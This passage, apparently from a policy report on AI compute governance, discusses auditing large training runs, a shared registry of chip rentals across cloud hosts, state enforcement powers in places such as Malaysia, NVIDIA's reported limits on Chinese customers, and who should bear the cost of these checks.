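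An outside auditor can replace some of the evidence that a merger removes. With its own power meter and access to the network equipment, the auditor could do roughly what an independent host does for a rented run. If it missed 20% of violations, and its misses were independent of the developer's, it would reduce the expected loss from $8 million to $1.6 million. The audit would therefore be worth up to $6.4 million a run, about twice the cost of the host's check in the example.

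Government inspectors can demand entry, and they don't risk losing a contract if they find too many problems. But they need scarce technical staff, and a government that wants its own developers to win may not inspect them closely. When one company fills every role, the first check to add is probably an auditor, with inspectors making surprise visits to test the auditor's meters. A national inspector's powers normally end at the border, so a company with data centres in several countries would need either several inspectorates or an auditor that all those countries accept.

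### When each host sees only a part

A regulator can also miss a large run when it is split among several companies. If the developer in the example divides its 12,288 chips equally among three hosts, each host sees 4,096 chips, 8.8 million chip-hours and about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule requiring hosts to report anyone who uses more than 20 million chip-hours in a quarter would produce no reports, and no host would see a run above California's threshold.

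The American export rule counts linked data centres together, but two unrelated hosts can't calculate the total unless somebody tells them they share a customer. Hosts may also need to know who their customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide that information.

A shared record could solve much of the problem. For each large rental, the host would enter the customer's ultimate owner, the site, the type and number of chips, the dates and the chip-hours. Whoever kept the record would add up the entries for each owner and ask questions when the total passed the threshold. The total would be only an upper limit on the computing used for any one run, because a developer might train on one host's chips and serve users on another's. Large, regular exchanges of data between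 the sites would suggest a single run.

| Possible keeper | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It knows all its hosts | It is the company under scrutiny |
| Chip vendor | It may already receive readings from many hosts | It sees only its own chips and may own part of the developer |
| Association of hosts | Its members have the bills | Rivals could learn about one another's customers |
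| National regulator | It can compel hosts to report | It has limited power abroad |
| International body | It could combine several countries' records | Governments would have to agree to create and trust it |

A national regulator is the most practical choice to start with, and parts of such a record already exist. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will get monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned recipients in five countries. According to the National Law Review, the reports include the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. Norway requires data centres to register and report basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, but the chip count would cover only chips under American export controls, so a regulator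 who used it for compute accounting would miss any Chinese chips.

The record would contain valuable secrets. A jump in a developer's chip-hours suggests that a new model is coming, and a list of sites would help a thief or saboteur. Hashing customers' names wouldn't hide much, since so few companies rent at this scale that anyone could hash every likely name and compare the results. It would be safer for the keeper to keep the entries confidential and disclose only that a total had crossed the threshold.

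Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, recommends a confidential channel for Malaysia in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most operators there have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He adds that colocation companies, which provide the physical infrastructure for other companies' machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. The company that rents out the chips should therefore make the entry, and the colocation company should report who its tenants are and how much power they use.

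### Which states could enforce a duty on hosts?

A state can most easily enforce rules on machines inside its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where six leading American and Chinese cloud companies offered NVIDIA's AI chips in October 2023. The chips were available in 101 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres), including 27 in China and 22 in the United States.

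Fifteen other countries had chips recent enough to be useful for training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call them the "Compute North" and suggest these countries could require an audit of a developer's code and data before a run starts. Thirteen countries in the "Compute South" had only an older chip, better suited to running models than to training them, so they could mainly control which finished models ran there. The rest of the world, the "Compute Desert", had neither kind of chip in these clouds. Richer countries there might still use diplomacy or build their own computing, but poorer ones have little prospect of governing AI through control of computing.

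The map counts regions rather than chips, and it omits TPUs, private clusters and smaller hosts. It is also already out of date. In 2023 Malaysia had one region on the list, with only the older chip. By November 2026 the country's data centres had a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, of which, by industry estimates, about half served the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

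Malaysia now has AI chips on its territory but lacks information about who buys and uses them. It requires no licence to import the chips and has not required hosts to disclose their end users. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers. Earlier, in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he argued that the United States, as the producer of the chips, should also vet the buyers and tell Malaysia who they are.

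His proposal makes sense on cost grounds. NVIDIA and its resellers have the sales records, and Malaysia can send someone into the building, but neither side could account for all the chips alone.

A host's home country also has some power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a 2018 American law, the Cloud Act, allows warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere. The United States may therefore be able to get records from an American host in Malaysia that Malaysia doesn't yet collect. The United States has no such power over a Malaysian host, except through the chips that the host wants to buy.

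### The reported limit on Chinese customers

NVIDIA may already be using that power. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud hosts to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the report relied on five unnamed people, and NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* says that the limit covers new contracts worldwide and that sales staff apparently passed it on without putting it in any official document. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a firmer account from CNBC, in which NVIDIA itself had said that it would not sell to hosts renting more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

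The accounts also disagree on whether the limit applies to revenue, services or chips, which could change the result. Suppose a host rents 6,000 chips to Chinese companies at $2 an hour and 4,000 to other customers at $3.50. The host would pass if the limit applied to revenue, because non-Chinese customers provide 54% of it, but those customers use only 40% of the chips.

According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, a Singapore host said it had become difficult to find enough international customers outside America, and a representative said strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". A host renting 7,000 chips to Chinese companies and 3,000 to others would have to find non-Chinese customers for about 4,300 more chips, or cut its Chinese business to about 2,900 chips as contracts ended.

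Since the November rule, smaller hosts have described worse problems. CNBC's sources say sellers of NVIDIA's chips now tell specialist AI clouds to take no Chinese customers. NVIDIA has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, reprinted from the Financial Times. NVIDIA declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the halt is temporary. An executive at one cloud company complained of "no guidance on execution" while the 90-day deadline for a licence was running. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore host that planned to rent chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

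The reported limit is a weak check on training runs. A host with 100,000 chips could obey it and still rent 49,000 to one Chinese developer, four times as many as in the example run. An American developer could rent all 100,000 without anyone asking what it was training.

### Is it fair to make these hosts pay?

Smaller Asian hosts have little influence over frontier AI, and their governments have little say in American export law. Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Honest hosts are losing business partly because of other companies' alleged smuggling. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that American-owned hosts in Malaysia, which include some of the world's richest companies, are exempt from the new licence for chip shipments, while independent local operators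 face an indefinite wait. The ability-to-pay principle would instead exempt the local operators and require the American-owned hosts to get the licence.

The benefit principle is less favourable to the local hosts. Chinese customers drove the region's data-centre boom, and many rented there because American law stopped them from buying the chips. Some of the lost business existed only because of the gap the new rule closes. The national cost also looks modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that its worst case would lower Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points, although a few companies and their workers would probably bear much of the loss.

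The security case for checking runs abroad is that a dangerous run is no safer in Malaysia than in Texas. If small hosts abroad were exempt, developers with something to hide would have a reason to use them. American officials fear that such runs could support weapons programmes or cyberattacks. The amount of computing rented abroad can also be large. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent 100,000 chips in South-East Asia, about eight times as many as in the example run. It also reports a White House claim that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used restricted NVIDIA chips at a site in Thailand. A dangerous model would also put people in the host countries at risk, so they have their own interest in the checks.

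This is a good reason to require small foreign hosts to check runs, but a weaker reason to make them pay for the checks. NVIDIA booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, including some sales from Taiwan and China. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $104 million, enough to check almost 30 runs at the $3.5 million per run given earlier.

The security case for the rule would also be more persuasive abroad if American developers faced the same safety checks. A customer's nationality doesn't show whether its model is dangerous, and host countries may suspect that the rule is partly meant to protect an American lead. That would give them less reason to search for violations. The United States needs their help to get inspectors into the buildings. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard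 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Giving Malaysia the list of chip buyers it asked for would be much easier than imposing such restrictions, and would let Malaysian officials start checking where the chips are.
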